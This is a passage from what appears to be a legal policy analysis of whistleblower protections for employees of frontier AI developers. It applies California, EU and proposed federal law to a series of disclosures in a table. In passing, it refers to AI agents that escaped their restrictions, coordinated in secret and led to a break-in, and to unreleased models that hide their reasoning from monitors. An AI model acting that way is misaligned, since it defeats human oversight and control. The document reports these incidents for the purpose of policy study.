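To rely on section 1102.5, she would have needed reason to believe that OpenAI had broken a law, and so far the agents had misused only OpenAI's own software. SB 53 would probably have covered someone in her job. But she would have had to foresee harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the later break-in caused far less harm than that. In an EU country, the AI Act's exemption for research before release would have applied.

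The federal bill would have given her the best chance of protection. She could have argued that agents that escape their restrictions and coordinate in secret pose a substantial and specific danger, and that continuing the tests was a failure to respond to it. But her colleagues would have testified that the tests seemed safe to continue. A jury would probably have believed her after the attack, but she would have had to decide two weeks before it whether to speak. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that it is unclear whether present law would protect such an employee.

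### The disclosures against the laws

The table applies the laws to the disclosures from the cases, as if each had happened today and Congress had passed the federal bill as introduced. The European column assumes the person worked in the EU. "Likely", "uncertain" and "unlikely" are judgements based on the wording of each law, since no court has ruled on any of these disclosures.

| Disclosure | Recipient | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
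|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Press | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Complaint about those agreements | SEC | Likely | No | No | Uncertain |
| Right to Warn letter | Public | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Bing test, stolen messages, GPT-4o testing and the compute pledge | Press | No | No | Uncertain; unlikely for the pledge | No |
| Aschenbrenner's memo on security | OpenAI's board | Unlikely | Uncertain | Likely | Likely |
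| Meta's chatbot rules | Press | No | No | Uncertain | No |
| Reviewers' advice to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user | OpenAI's leaders | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| The decision not to call | Press | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Beiermeister's objections to "adult mode" | Inside OpenAI | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's silence about the wiki incident | Press | No | No | Uncertain | No |
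| Resignation statements of autumn 2026 | Public | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Unreleased models that hide their reasoning | Press | No | No | Uncertain | No |
| Korbak's and Balesni's warnings about monitoring | Inside OpenAI | Unlikely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| What they told METR and Greenblatt | Outside researchers | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Eight of the fourteen disclosures in the table went to the press or the public, and the federal bill would protect none of them. Only the complaint to the SEC went to an official, and existing law probably already protects it.

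The bill would most clearly protect Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo. He warned OpenAI's board that foreign adversaries could steal the company's secrets, a risk close to the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. He would still have to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI could try to prove that it would have dismissed him for the alleged leak alone.

Tumbler Ridge is a harder case because the bill refers to a danger that the "use of artificial intelligence" may pose, and a company could say that the danger came from a person with a gun. A reviewer who had called the Canadian police would also have had to argue that "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" includes a foreign one, though the text doesn't say that the agency must be American.

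The federal bill does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive protected reports. It protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, which might include an auditor the company hires. METR probably would not count, because it took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers who want companies to accept embedded evaluators could add them to the list in one sentence, with a duty of confidentiality.

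The federal bill is still relevant to these cases. Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni all lost their jobs after raising concerns inside OpenAI, whatever the reasons for the dismissals. Most of the anonymous sources who spoke to reporters seem not to have been identified. A law that protected only internal reports would therefore cover some of the people most exposed to retaliation, though not the disclosures that informed the public.

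### Objections to the step from gap to statute

The table includes only disclosures that came out, so it can't show how many other employees kept quiet. The fact that everyone in it spoke without special protection therefore doesn't show that protection is unnecessary, but the table doesn't show that protection would work either. LawAI expects a new statute to bring more people forward, partly because publicity and clear rules would encourage even those whom existing law already covers. This is plausible, but LawAI offers no measurements, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that more employees revealed corporate fraud after Congress protected them in 2002.

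The sources' choice of recipients is more awkward for supporters. A reporter can promise anonymity and publish within days, and OpenAI abandoned most of its exit terms within a week of Vox's first article. An official can demand documents but may do nothing, or act in secret. People who now go to the press will change their behaviour only if protection for reports to officials makes officials the better choice. The public may then learn less, because a source who would have spoken to Reuters may instead file a confidential report. In the simple formula for the gain from protection, a fact counts as revealed in either case. But a regulator probably needs the public to know unless it has the power to stop a dangerous release.

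Others object that employees fear for their careers more than for their current jobs. There are only a few frontier developers, and their managers know one another. The federal bill forbids an employer from blacklisting a whistleblower, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so it does not seem to cover a rival company that quietly declines to hire her.

The money would not make up for that. An engineer on the median Anthropic package receives about $557,000 a year, half of it in equity. If OpenAI or Anthropic dismissed her and she won her case after 18 months without work, double back pay would come to about $836,000, assuming it counts only the cash half. If she found an equally well-paid job after two months, it would be about $93,000, because courts normally subtract earnings from other jobs. The award grows with the time she spends shut out of the industry,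 which partly answers the objection. But it covers only the period up to the judgment, and her career might suffer for much longer. The bill also offers no reward for a useful tip, as Legal 500 notes.

The problem is even more urgent for workers on H-1B visas, the usual visa for foreign specialists. They generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but the Department of Labor has 180 days before they can take their case to court. The department can order provisional reinstatement sooner, but they can't count on that. A reliably anonymous channel would probably help them, and anyone worried about their reputation, more than the right to sue.

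Companies have a strong secrecy argument for protecting only disclosures made to officials or people inside the company. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a developer obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing how a model does something dangerous could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A regulator can usually judge a technical warning without publishing it.

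But the same limit leaves out the exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules, which contained little that a rival could use. Congress could borrow the EU's compromise and let an employee go public if officials have done nothing for three months, while still forbidding the release of model weights and technical designs. But three months is a long time in this industry, and an exception for imminent danger would lead to arguments about what counts as imminent.

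Finally, the lack of information is as much a reason for audits and mandated reports as for protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws do have two advantages over these alternatives. LawAI describes them as minimally burdensome to industry and easy to implement, because a company that doesn't retaliate has little to do. They can also cover dangers that nobody thought to put in a reporting rule. But these advantages are of little use without a competent recipient, and the federal bill creates no office to receive or investigate reports. LawAI recommends that any federal law include one.

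### Use of the new channels

California's attorney general is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about reports from SB 53's covered employees every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, there are no official figures on whether they use the channel. The AI Office opened an online tool for reports about the AI Act in November 2025, nine months before the directive's protection applied to such reports. People can use the tool anonymously. The directive is addressed to EU member states, so it doesn't require the AI Office to publish how many reports it receives.

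California's first count of reports will be hard to interpret. If the attorney general received only two in 2026, that could mean few covered employees saw a catastrophic risk or few dared to report one. Others may have gone to a journalist instead, or to a different agency under section 1102.5. The count would be more useful if the attorney general also disclosed how many people the law covers, how many reports led to an investigation and how many of the employees who made reports kept their jobs.
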